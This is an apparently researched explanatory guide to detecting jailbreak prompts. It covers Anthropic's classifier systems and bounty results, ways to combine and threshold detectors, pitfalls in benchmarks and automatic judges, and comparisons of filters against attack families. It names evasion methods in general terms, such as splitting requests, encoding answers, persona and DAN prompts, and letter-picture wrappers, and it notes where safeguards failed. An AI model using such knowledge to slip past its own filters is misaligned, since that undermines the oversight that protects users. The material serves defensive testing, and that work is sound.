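The output filter gives a score after every token, predicting from the answer so far whether the whole answer will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new data. In principle, a bank could use the same method with a constitution about investment advice.

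**The bounty program.** Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. A grading model compared the answers they obtained with those from a model without safety training, and an answer counted if it had at least half as much of the relevant detail.

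The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports. They tried DAN-style templates among many other techniques. No report answered all ten questions, and nine reports answered more than six. No report answered more than five when the answers had to be as detailed as the unrestricted model's. According to Sharma and colleagues, many high-scoring answers exploited the grading, for example by being very long.

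The researchers later reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts on different configurations. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for the normal safety-trained model. It fell to 2% with the input filter and to 0.5% with both filters. The input filter evidently stopped most of the attacks, but the output filter stopped about three quarters of the rest.

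The prototype was far too strict for real use. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

Anthropic then trained an improved version, with smaller classifiers and many more harmless training examples, and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

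In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration of the system for a week. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The demonstration graded every attempt automatically, which a real attacker couldn't count on. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have updated them after the first success.

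### The 2026 system

Further testing exposed two weaknesses of separate input and output filters. Attackers could spread a request over several harmless-looking pieces, or have the model write its answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had read the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two filters with one exchange classifier, which first checks the message alone and then checks the answer and message together as the model writes the answer.

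They tested each new design by paying people to attack it with eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. Attackers found 13 vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. At the older rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the exchange classifier and the two systems that followed it together had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, when the older rate would have produced 18 or 19. The bounties and questions changed between some of the tests, but this larger gap probably reflects a real improvement.

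**The cascade.** The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair of filters. To save money, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the large one, which makes the decision. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates, the average cost is

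C = c₁ + e · c₂

The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Together with newer models and faster software, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier.

A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the developers can set the first stage's threshold low. They have to, because the second stage never receives an attack that the first stage misses.

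The first stage uses most of the compute, so Cunningham and colleagues next replaced it with a linear probe, which uses almost none. In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The formula then gives about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier total, which agrees with the eightfold reduction they report.

**Smoothing the probe.** A probe that gives a score at every token can raise a false alarm because of a single odd token. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over the last 16 tokens:

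z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In operation the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

Training posed a further problem. The labels described whole exchanges, but a harmful answer often starts with harmless sentences. If training treated every token in it as harmful, the probe would learn to distrust ordinary openings. The researchers therefore weighted each token's contribution to the training error by

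wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ), where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange

The tokens with the highest scores now count most. The probe is barely penalized for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer, but it is heavily penalized for a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange. With both changes and activations from every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks in a set of some 7,000 earlier attempts succeeded. The probe almost matched the larger of the two classifiers on this measure, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

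When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score gives a weight of 0.55 to the probe's score and 0.45 to the classifier's. The table compares the four systems. The first row shows the 2025 design, rebuilt for these tests.

| System | Compute, relative to first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
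| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

People attacked the final system for about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but no universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty program for the cascade without the probe had also found no universal jailbreak. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside that program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty program may not attract the attackers who are most likely to succeed, so such experts might still be able to find a universal jailbreak for the final system.

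Anthropic describes the change in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, as an 87% drop, and estimates that the new system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Users do now meet very few refusals, about one in 2,000 requests. But the two figures were measured differently. The 0.38% is an increase in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of requests flagged during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so the exchange classifier and the probe account for little of the drop. The final system even refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe.

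An average false-positive rate across all users can also hide a much higher rate among specialists. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier for a known jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". But in August the company cut the model's blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker.

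### Combining two detectors

Suppose a system has two detectors that each miss 10% of jailbreak prompts, and it acts if either one raises a flag. An attack gets through only if both miss it, and the probability of that is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second detector misses 10% of the attacks that the first one misses, so the combination misses 1% of all attacks. If the second fails on half of the attacks that the first one misses, the combination misses 5%. If both fail on exactly the same attacks, the combination misses 10%, the same as either detector alone.

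The either-flags rule also raises the false-positive rate. If each detector flags 1% of harmless messages and these errors are independent, the combination flags 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% of them. Requiring both detectors to flag a message lowers the false-positive rate to 0.01%, but it also lowers the detection rate from 90% to 81%.

Detectors that read the same text and learned from the same examples tend to make similar mistakes. A probe and a separate classifier have different inputs, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their scores on attacks were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so averaging a probe's score with a classifier's improved detection much more than averaging two classifiers' scores. With averaging, the deployer can also use a single threshold to hold the false-positive rate at a chosen level instead of letting it grow with each added detector.

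Kramár and colleagues instead set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts messages below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and uses a language model to classify only those in between. With about 8% of messages going to the language model, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. This approach needs fewer second-stage calls than Anthropic's cascade because clear attacks skip that stage too, but it means the probe alone can flag a customer's message.

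Even a low measured correlation describes only the attacks in the test. An adaptive attacker looks for the messages on which both detectors fail.

### What the system does after a flag

The simplest response is to block the message or stop the answer. If the user is already reading the answer, this works only if the software stops sending it immediately. In the bounty program for Anthropic's prototype, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the company found that the output filter had worked, but the software had kept sending the participant up to 128 tokens after the filter raised a flag.

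A system can also respond to a flag by steering the model towards a harmless reply, and Alfano and colleagues designed their probe for such systems. The probe's score should fall once the model refuses or offers acceptable help, so that the reply can continue, and rise again if the model later starts to assist with the attack. A bank's assistant could respond to a demand for a share tip by explaining how its savings accounts work. A customer whose harmless message set off the detector would then at least get a useful reply, so false alarms would do less harm.

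Escalation sends the case to a slower but better detector, or to a person. A second classifier can decide while the customer waits, but a human reviewer usually can't, so human review suits actions that can be delayed, such as changing an account.

Logging records the flag without interfering with the conversation. Anthropic measured its 0.05% rate this way, by running the new classifiers on real traffic before they affected users. Logs also show which accounts trigger flags repeatedly. Anthropic has suggested investigating these users more closely and updating the classifiers if the users have found a weakness.

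Suspending an account is the most drastic option, and a single flag is poor grounds for it. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 39% chance of triggering at least one flag. The chance of triggering three or more is only about 1.4% if the errors are independent. They often won't be, because a toxicologist or a novelist may repeatedly trigger the detector for the same innocent reason. Someone should therefore read the flagged messages before suspending the account.

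## How should a detector be tested?

Testers should fix the detector's threshold first, then run the detector on known jailbreak prompts, grouped by family, and on a large sample of real harmless messages. They should measure the detection rate for each family, the false-positive rate, and the delay and cost the detector adds. Many published tests skip some of this, so a detector with an almost perfect score can still miss whole families of attacks or flag far too many customers.

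### Attack prompts, harmful content and harmful output

A detector may look for attack prompts or for harmful content, and a message can contain either without the other. For example, an attack prompt might only tell a bank's assistant to ignore its instructions and write a poem, and a harmful request might ask outright how to make a poison.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested two Meta detectors on the same collection of messages. Prompt Guard 2, which looks for attacks, flagged 48.5% of the jailbreak prompts and 36.7% of the plain harmful requests. Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, flagged 28.9% of the jailbreak prompts and 97.4% of the plain harmful requests. A high score on harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch jailbreak prompts such as DAN.

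Preventing harmful output depends on the whole system. The model may refuse a DAN prompt that the detector missed, or answer one that the detector flagged if the system only records flags. To measure prevention, testers have to send the attacks to the complete assistant and check its answers. A bank testing its assistant also has to treat stock tips as forbidden output, which general test sets don't.

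### When attacks are rare

Suppose an assistant receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are jailbreak prompts. A detector with a detection rate of 95% flags 950 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages, so only about 9% of its flags are right. This share is called precision. If π is the share of messages that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

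precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, catching every attack instead of 95% of them would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic, which inflates precision. *CT0* (2026) reports a precision of 98.4% for a two-stage detector on 2,000 attacks and only 210 harmless prompts. With the same detection rate (94.4%) and false-positive rate (14.8%), precision would fall to about 0.6% if one message in 1,000 were an attack. The harmless prompts in the test were deliberately similar to attacks, so the detector would probably produce fewer false positives on ordinary messages.

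The choice of harmless messages matters about as much as the share of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector whose precision was 11.7% when 2% of cases were attacks and the rest were ordinary harmless ones. Its precision was 3.9% when the harmless cases were all difficult.

### Setting the threshold

Testers usually choose a false-positive budget, α, and set the threshold from harmless messages alone. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as

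τ = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C }

Here C is a calibration set of harmless messages, s(x) is the detector's score for message x, and Q₁₋α is the score that a share 1 − α of the messages in C score at or below. With 1,000 calibration messages and a budget of α = 1%, the testers set the threshold so that ten messages score above it.

The testers must set the detector's threshold before they see any test results. If they adjust it afterwards, the result partly measures how well they fitted it to the test. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) applies this rule strictly: it limits two alarm rates in advance, chooses the lowest threshold that respects both limits on known sources, and only then tests the detector on an unseen source.

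A threshold is also specific to one trained copy of a detector. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same classifier five times, changing only the random starting point. The best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the five copies performed about equally well. A deployer that installs a new version and keeps the old threshold may therefore get a very different false-positive rate.

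### What AUROC measures

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is therefore the average detection rate across all false-positive rates, including ones like 50% that no business would accept.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks when few false positives are allowed. For example, if every prompt in a family of jailbreaks scores above 940 of 1,000 harmless messages and below the other 60, the AUROC is 0.94, because an attack outscores a random harmless message 94% of the time. But to catch any of these prompts, the detector has to flag the 60 harmless messages that score higher, or 6%. If it is allowed to flag at most 5% of harmless messages, it misses the whole family.

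### The "Beyond AUROC" study

Tehabsim and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal state: GradSafe, a linear probe, HiddenDetect and MTK. HiddenDetect checks the model's activations for signals related to refusal. MTK compares a message with 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious, at each layer of the model. It flags the message if its pattern of nearest neighbors is unusual for a harmless one. They compared these detectors with a windowed perplexity filter.

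The researchers ran all five detectors on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using published prompts from twelve attack families. They assumed the attacker did not adapt to the detector. They set each threshold twice, first on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then on about 1,000 real user prompts from the ToxicChat dataset.

The table gives the range over the four models. The false-positive column gives the rate on real users' prompts when the threshold was set to allow 5% false positives on Dolly. The detection columns give averages over the twelve families, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

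| Detector | AUROC | False positives (budget 5%) | Detection at 5% budget | Detection at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.91–0.96 | 11.6–27.2% | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| GradSafe | 0.79–0.95 | 7.8–30.4% | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.59–0.93 | 2.6–9.8% | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.88–0.95 | 12.4–19.8% | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.52–0.60 | 12.2–17.4% | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

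Most of the thresholds set on curated prompts produced false-positive rates well above the 5% limit. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the actual rate to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded even that. On a second set of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. The thresholds were too low because the curated prompts got lower scores than the real ones.

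Correcting the threshold reduced both false alarms and the detection rate. The linear probe on Llama 2, for example, detected 70.5% of attacks on average, down from 95.4%. At a 1% false-alarm budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model, although the highest AUROC was 0.96.

The averages also conceal large differences between families. These are MTK's detection rates at the 5% budget, for four of the twelve:

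| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild prompts | 96.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% |
| AutoDAN (templates evolved by software) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| Requests translated into Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| SAA (template with an optimized suffix) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |

MTK's AUROC was at least 0.85 in all sixteen cases. Its AUROC for SAA on Llama 2 was 0.94, and its detection rate in that case increased from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

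The in-the-wild family is the closest to DAN, and MTK detected 77 of its 80 prompts. That is encouraging for a deployer who worries mainly about famous prompts, but with so few prompts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 90% to 99%. A 5% false-positive rate would also mean about 50,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a million messages. MTK's average detection rate over all families fell sharply when the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, so its rate for in-the-wild prompts may well fall too.

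Tehabsim and colleagues also replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change cut that average from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't improve detection of SAA. An update against one attack can evidently weaken a detector against others, so testers need to retest the detector on every family after each update.

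The researchers measured false positives on only 500 prompts at a time, so a rate of 1% is five prompts. They also had to adapt HiddenDetect, as well as GradSafe on three of the models, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking. But the overshoot appeared in very different detectors, including the perplexity filter, so one faulty adaptation is unlikely to explain it.

### Choosing the attacks and the harmless messages

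A test can be too easy if its attacks resemble the detector's training examples. Shire and Kim therefore kept each prompt and all its paraphrases on the same side of the split between training and test data. Fomin went further and held out entire datasets. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test messages came from the same 18 datasets, and 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. The score probably fell partly because a probe can learn to recognize the datasets it was trained on. A simple classifier identified a message's dataset 96.6% of the time, and many of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless messages.

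Both the form and the wording of a detector's training examples affect its test results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found that the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in one public benchmark at a 1% false-positive rate, and 2.1% in another. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full inputs from the first benchmark. Deployers should ask vendors what their detectors were trained on, and include some attacks in their tests that have never been public.

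A test should also include difficult harmless prompts from real users. Shire and Kim's best classifier flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of real users' harmless prompts that touched on security, instructions or model behavior. They then wrote 419 harmless examples of this kind and added them to the training data. The false-positive rate on similar hand-written test prompts dropped from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the real users' prompts it was still 31.0%. A test with only invented difficult cases would have made the problem look solved.

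The share of harmless texts that a detector flags can also depend on their subject. Another of their classifiers flagged 0.2% of harmless medical texts, 1.0% of financial ones and 25.4% of legal ones, though the legal figure varied widely between training runs. A bank whose customers paste in contract terms should include such messages in its test.

### Errors of automatic judges

Testing the complete assistant produces thousands of answers, and researchers usually use another model to judge which ones contain forbidden material. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared the verdicts of six such models with human labels on two datasets of 400 and 330 answers.

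The best judge, JADES, splits the forbidden question into smaller ones and scores the answer on each. Its verdicts matched people's on 92.3% of the first dataset and 95.2% of the second, and it wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench gives a single overall verdict, which matched people's 85.5% of the time on the second dataset. But only 64.7% of the attacks it counted as successes had succeeded, partly because that dataset contains no refusals and few successful attacks.

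These errors matter most when a defense works well. If p is the true attack success rate, r the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and f the share of failures that it counts as successes, the measured rate is

measured rate = r · p + f · (1 − p)

Suppose a judge correctly identifies 90% of successful attacks (r) and mistakes 5% of failed attacks for successes (f). If half of all attacks succeed, the judge measures a success rate of 47.5%, which is close to the true rate. If only 1% succeed, it measures 5.9%, and most of the attacks it counts as successes actually failed. Testers can avoid some of these errors by counting every blocked message as a failed attack without using the judge.

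Judges can also miss real harm. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 human-labeled answers. A classifier built for the task detected 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of its positive verdicts were right. Three small general-purpose models detected only 6% to 65%. Adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts. Gao had not tuned the judges' instructions, and Mu got much better results from a larger model with published scoring rules, so the method can work.

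Gao recommends multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false successes. Dividing the result by the judge's recall, r, would also add back the successes the judge missed. Precision depends on how many attacks succeed, so testers have to estimate it on a sample of answers from their own test and can't take it from a paper.

Asking several judges to vote is not a reliable solution. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them close to chance on average. Another judge had already marked every answer in the comparison as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals, so the result applies to difficult cases. On some topics, the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. Errors also vary by subject. The automatic evaluation in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) matched human judgments on 89.0% of 600 examples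 but missed a third of the successful jailbreaks about biology. A clinic should therefore check its judge specifically on medical answers.

Even human reviewers need a clear standard for harm. When Tehabsim and colleagues reread 40 answers that a common judge had labeled harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on. They therefore say their detection rates measure attack prompts caught, not harmful answers prevented.

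Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. A vendor that tries each prompt once will get a much lower rate than one that tries it 50 times and counts the prompt as successful if any try works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens some published comparisons to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

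### Delay and cost

Testers should measure the delay a detector adds on the deployer's own system at a busy time, and record both the median delay and the delay for the slowest 1% of messages. An average is misleading when a detector has two stages, because only some messages go through the second. The first stage in *CT0* takes about 8 milliseconds, but the two-stage version sent about 34% of test messages on to a slower model.

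The share of messages sent on also depends on the traffic. Nine in ten messages in that test were attacks, whereas the probe that Cunningham and colleagues ran on real traffic escalated about 5.5% of messages. Running cost depends on this share, so a deployer needs to test on its own messages to estimate the cost properly. The cost also includes staff time. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, reviewing the 10,940 flags in the million-message example would take about 365 hours.

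### A test that a deployer can run

A bank could test a detector as follows, with a false-positive budget of 0.1%:

1. **Define the outcomes.** Write down what counts as an attack prompt and what counts as a forbidden answer, including answers that break the bank's own rules. Decide in advance what detection rate, delay and cost would be acceptable.
2. **Collect harmless messages.** Take 20,000 recent customer messages, subject to privacy rules, and split them by customer into a calibration half and a test half. Staff should read the highest-scoring messages in each half and remove real attacks. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, each half contains about ten, enough to push a 0.1% threshold far too high.
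3. **Collect attacks.** Group known jailbreak prompts into families such as override prompts, DAN variants, other personas and translations. Combine them with requests that the bank forbids, and aim for at least 100 different prompts per family. Add some unpublished prompts written by staff.
4. **Fix the threshold.** Set it so that ten of the 10,000 calibration messages score above it. Record it with the version of the detector, its reference prompts and the way it splits long messages.
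5. **Run the test once.** Report the detection rate for each family and the false-positive rate, with margins of error. Ten false alarms in 10,000 messages are compatible with a true rate of about 0.05% to 0.18%. As a rule of thumb, no false alarms in n messages means that the true rate is probably below 3/n.
6. **Test the complete assistant.** Send it the same attacks with the detection layer on and then off, with the same number of attempts each time. Have people label a random sample of the answers, including some that the automatic judge considered harmless, and use their labels to correct the measured success rates.
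7. **Record flags on live traffic without blocking.** Do this for about a month, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, and measure delay and cost at the same time. Staff should read every flagged message to find the real precision. They should also read messages just below the threshold, because a random sample would contain very few missed attacks. In the million-message example, only about one unflagged message in 20,000 is an attack.
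8. **Repeat the test after changes.** A new model, a detector update, a change to the reference prompts or a new group of customers can each alter the results. Tests with attackers who adapt to the detector need a separate exercise, because a fixed set of known prompts can't measure how the detector would do against them.

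## How many known jailbreaks do detectors catch, and what do they block by mistake?

The best dedicated detectors catch roughly nine in ten of the jailbreak prompts shared publicly in 2022 and 2023. Most of them also flag many harmless messages, especially ones that resemble a jailbreak prompt or contain words such as "ignore". General language models used as detectors make fewer of these mistakes, but they miss more of the public prompts and take longer. Published results for a single product range from nearly perfect to useless, because researchers test different versions and count different things as attacks.

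### The 2023 baseline

Shen and colleagues added three external safeguards to GPT-3.5, one at a time, and repeated their jailbreak attacks. OpenAI's moderation endpoint checks the answer for 11 kinds of harmful content, such as violence and hate. The OpenChatKit moderation model checks the question and the answer. The jailbreak check in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to check whether the question breaks the rules. Without a safeguard, the average jailbreak prompt succeeded 68.5% of the time and the most effective one 99.4%.

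| Safeguard | Reduction in success, average prompt | Reduction in success, most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 9.1 points | 43.1 points |
| OpenChatKit moderation model | 3.0 points | 3.1 points |
| NeMo Guardrails | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |

With the best safeguard in place, the average jailbreak prompt still worked 59.4% of the time. NeMo Guardrails used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as its judge, and the same prompts could jailbreak that model.

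With the most effective jailbreak prompt, the endpoint blocked 83 percentage points' worth of health answers and 66 of financial ones. It blocked none when the same questions came without a jailbreak prompt. It has no category for medical or financial advice, so it was probably reacting to offensive material that the prompt added to the answers. A clinic or bank couldn't have relied on it to stop the advice itself.

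### Filters before and after the model

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer filters on both the user's message and the model's answer. They merged five public test sets and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 harmful requests in ten categories. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, a request for a tutorial on making a bomb is paired with a request for one on how bomb technology has evolved.

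The researchers ran ten kinds of attack against seven models and passed the prompts and answers through six filters, though one filter, GradSafe, reads only prompts. The table shows some results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The filter columns give the pass rate, which is the share of attacks where the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

| Attack | Success with no filter | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 | Prompt Guard |
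|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (templates evolved by software) | 86% | 42% | 10% | 38% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| TAP (prompts rewritten by another model) | 98% | 28% | 9% | 54% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| Template with an optimized suffix | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| DrAttack (request split into pieces) | 33% | 38% | 24% | 66% | 92% | 2% | 0% |
| CodeChameleon (request hidden in a coding task) | 44% | 56% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
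| DeepInception (stories within stories) | 0% | 27% | 12% | 18% | 85% | 1% | 0% |

Nearly every attack was caught by at least one filter. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated the practical threat by testing models without filters. The pass rates also overstate the danger somewhat, because they include attacks that the model refused.

Some filters raise far more false alarms than others. The next table shows how each filter handled the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts without any jailbreak, and how much delay it added.

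| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.455 s |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 s |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 s |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 s |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 s |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 s |

Prompt Guard flagged every harmless request, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless requests. The main result therefore depends mostly on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which flagged one harmless request in seven and cost about a cent per conversation. Llama Guard is a more practical compromise, though it missed about a fifth to a quarter of the split and hidden requests. The harmless requests were designed to be difficult, and ordinary customers would probably trigger fewer flags.

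The paper's table lists the delays in seconds, but its text gives the same numbers in milliseconds. Seconds must be right for o3, because a large reasoning model can't read a conversation and answer in 7 milliseconds. Some of the published pass rates are also impossible. For example, Prompt Guard supposedly flagged 100% of the DeepInception prompts on Mistral 7B but let 57% of them pass. The broad pattern holds across all seven models, but individual figures may be unreliable.

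This study can't establish how well filters catch the famous prompts, because software generated almost all of its attacks and none is a DAN prompt copied from a forum. The attackers also mostly didn't account for the filters, and the defense did much worse in a small trial where attackers accounted for one.

### Dedicated detectors and general models

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a broader comparison that includes prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia don't work for companies that sell detectors. For jailbreaks, they tested five dedicated detectors and 14 general models on about 19,000 prompts from four sets. They wrote one of the sets themselves by putting 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests into 13 types of jailbreak wrapper, such as role-play, encodings and pictures made of letters.

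This benchmark counts a harmless request as harmless even when it is in a jailbreak wrapper. The general models got a one-line instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or not, with no definition of a jailbreak. The table averages the rates over the sets, and only three of the four sets contain harmless prompts.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Delay | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
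|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (dedicated, commercial) | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| PIGuard (dedicated) | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 s | $0.066 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (dedicated) | 52.2% | 31.0% | 0.03 s | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1.049 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open weights) | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 s | $0.136 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.94 s | $0.941 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | $0.105 |
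| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 2.03 s | $1.249 |

The general models are clearly better at separating harmful from harmless requests here. Every dedicated detector had a false-positive rate above 25%, while GPT-5 mini caught more attacks than PIGuard and made about an eighth as many mistakes. But the general models are slower and more expensive. Checking a million messages would cost about $1,049 with GPT-5.2 but about $20 with the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2, which runs on the deployer's own hardware. The $20 figure assumes that the hardware is never idle.

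Newer and larger general models mostly made fewer false alarms but didn't catch more attacks. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.2 but missed more harmful ones. The false-positive rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes requests that Anthropic's own classifiers stopped before the model could give a verdict. Without those requests, it would be 3.5%.

Attacks that used pictures made of letters were the hardest for almost every detector to catch, with a median detection rate of 11.6%. PIGuard and LLM Guard, the two detectors that caught most of these attacks, also flagged most of the harmless letter pictures.

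### Public prompts and persona prompts

The detectors rank differently on the public prompts alone. This part of the benchmark uses 1,364 jailbreak prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, with duplicates removed. Waibl and colleagues give no separate figure for persona prompts because they pooled them with four related techniques, including false authority, hypothetical framing and nested stories. The last two columns below cover the pooled group.

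| Detector | Public prompts flagged | Harmful persona-type prompts flagged | Harmless persona-type prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 97.5% | 99.2% | 94% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 93.1% | 68.9% | 62% |
| PIGuard | 91.8% | 91.3% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.2% | 95.0% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.6% | 93.9% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6% | 92.4% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.5% | 92.4% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.1% | 67.4% | 10% |

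Dedicated detectors probably do so well on the public prompts partly because their developers trained them on the same prompts, which have been easy to download since 2023. The general models may also be losing points because many public prompts are reusable wrappers with an empty slot or a harmless sample question. A model that has to judge harm may correctly find none, but the benchmark counts that as a miss. The benchmark has no false-positive rate for this set because nobody has verified that the ordinary prompts in the collection are harmless.

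PIGuard, a dedicated detector, flagged harmful and harmless persona prompts at about the same rate, so it was evidently responding to the persona rather than the request. Whether this is a fault depends on the deployer. A bank loses little by blocking a customer who uses a DAN prompt to ask about opening hours, but a company that offers interactive fiction would block many of its users' ordinary messages.

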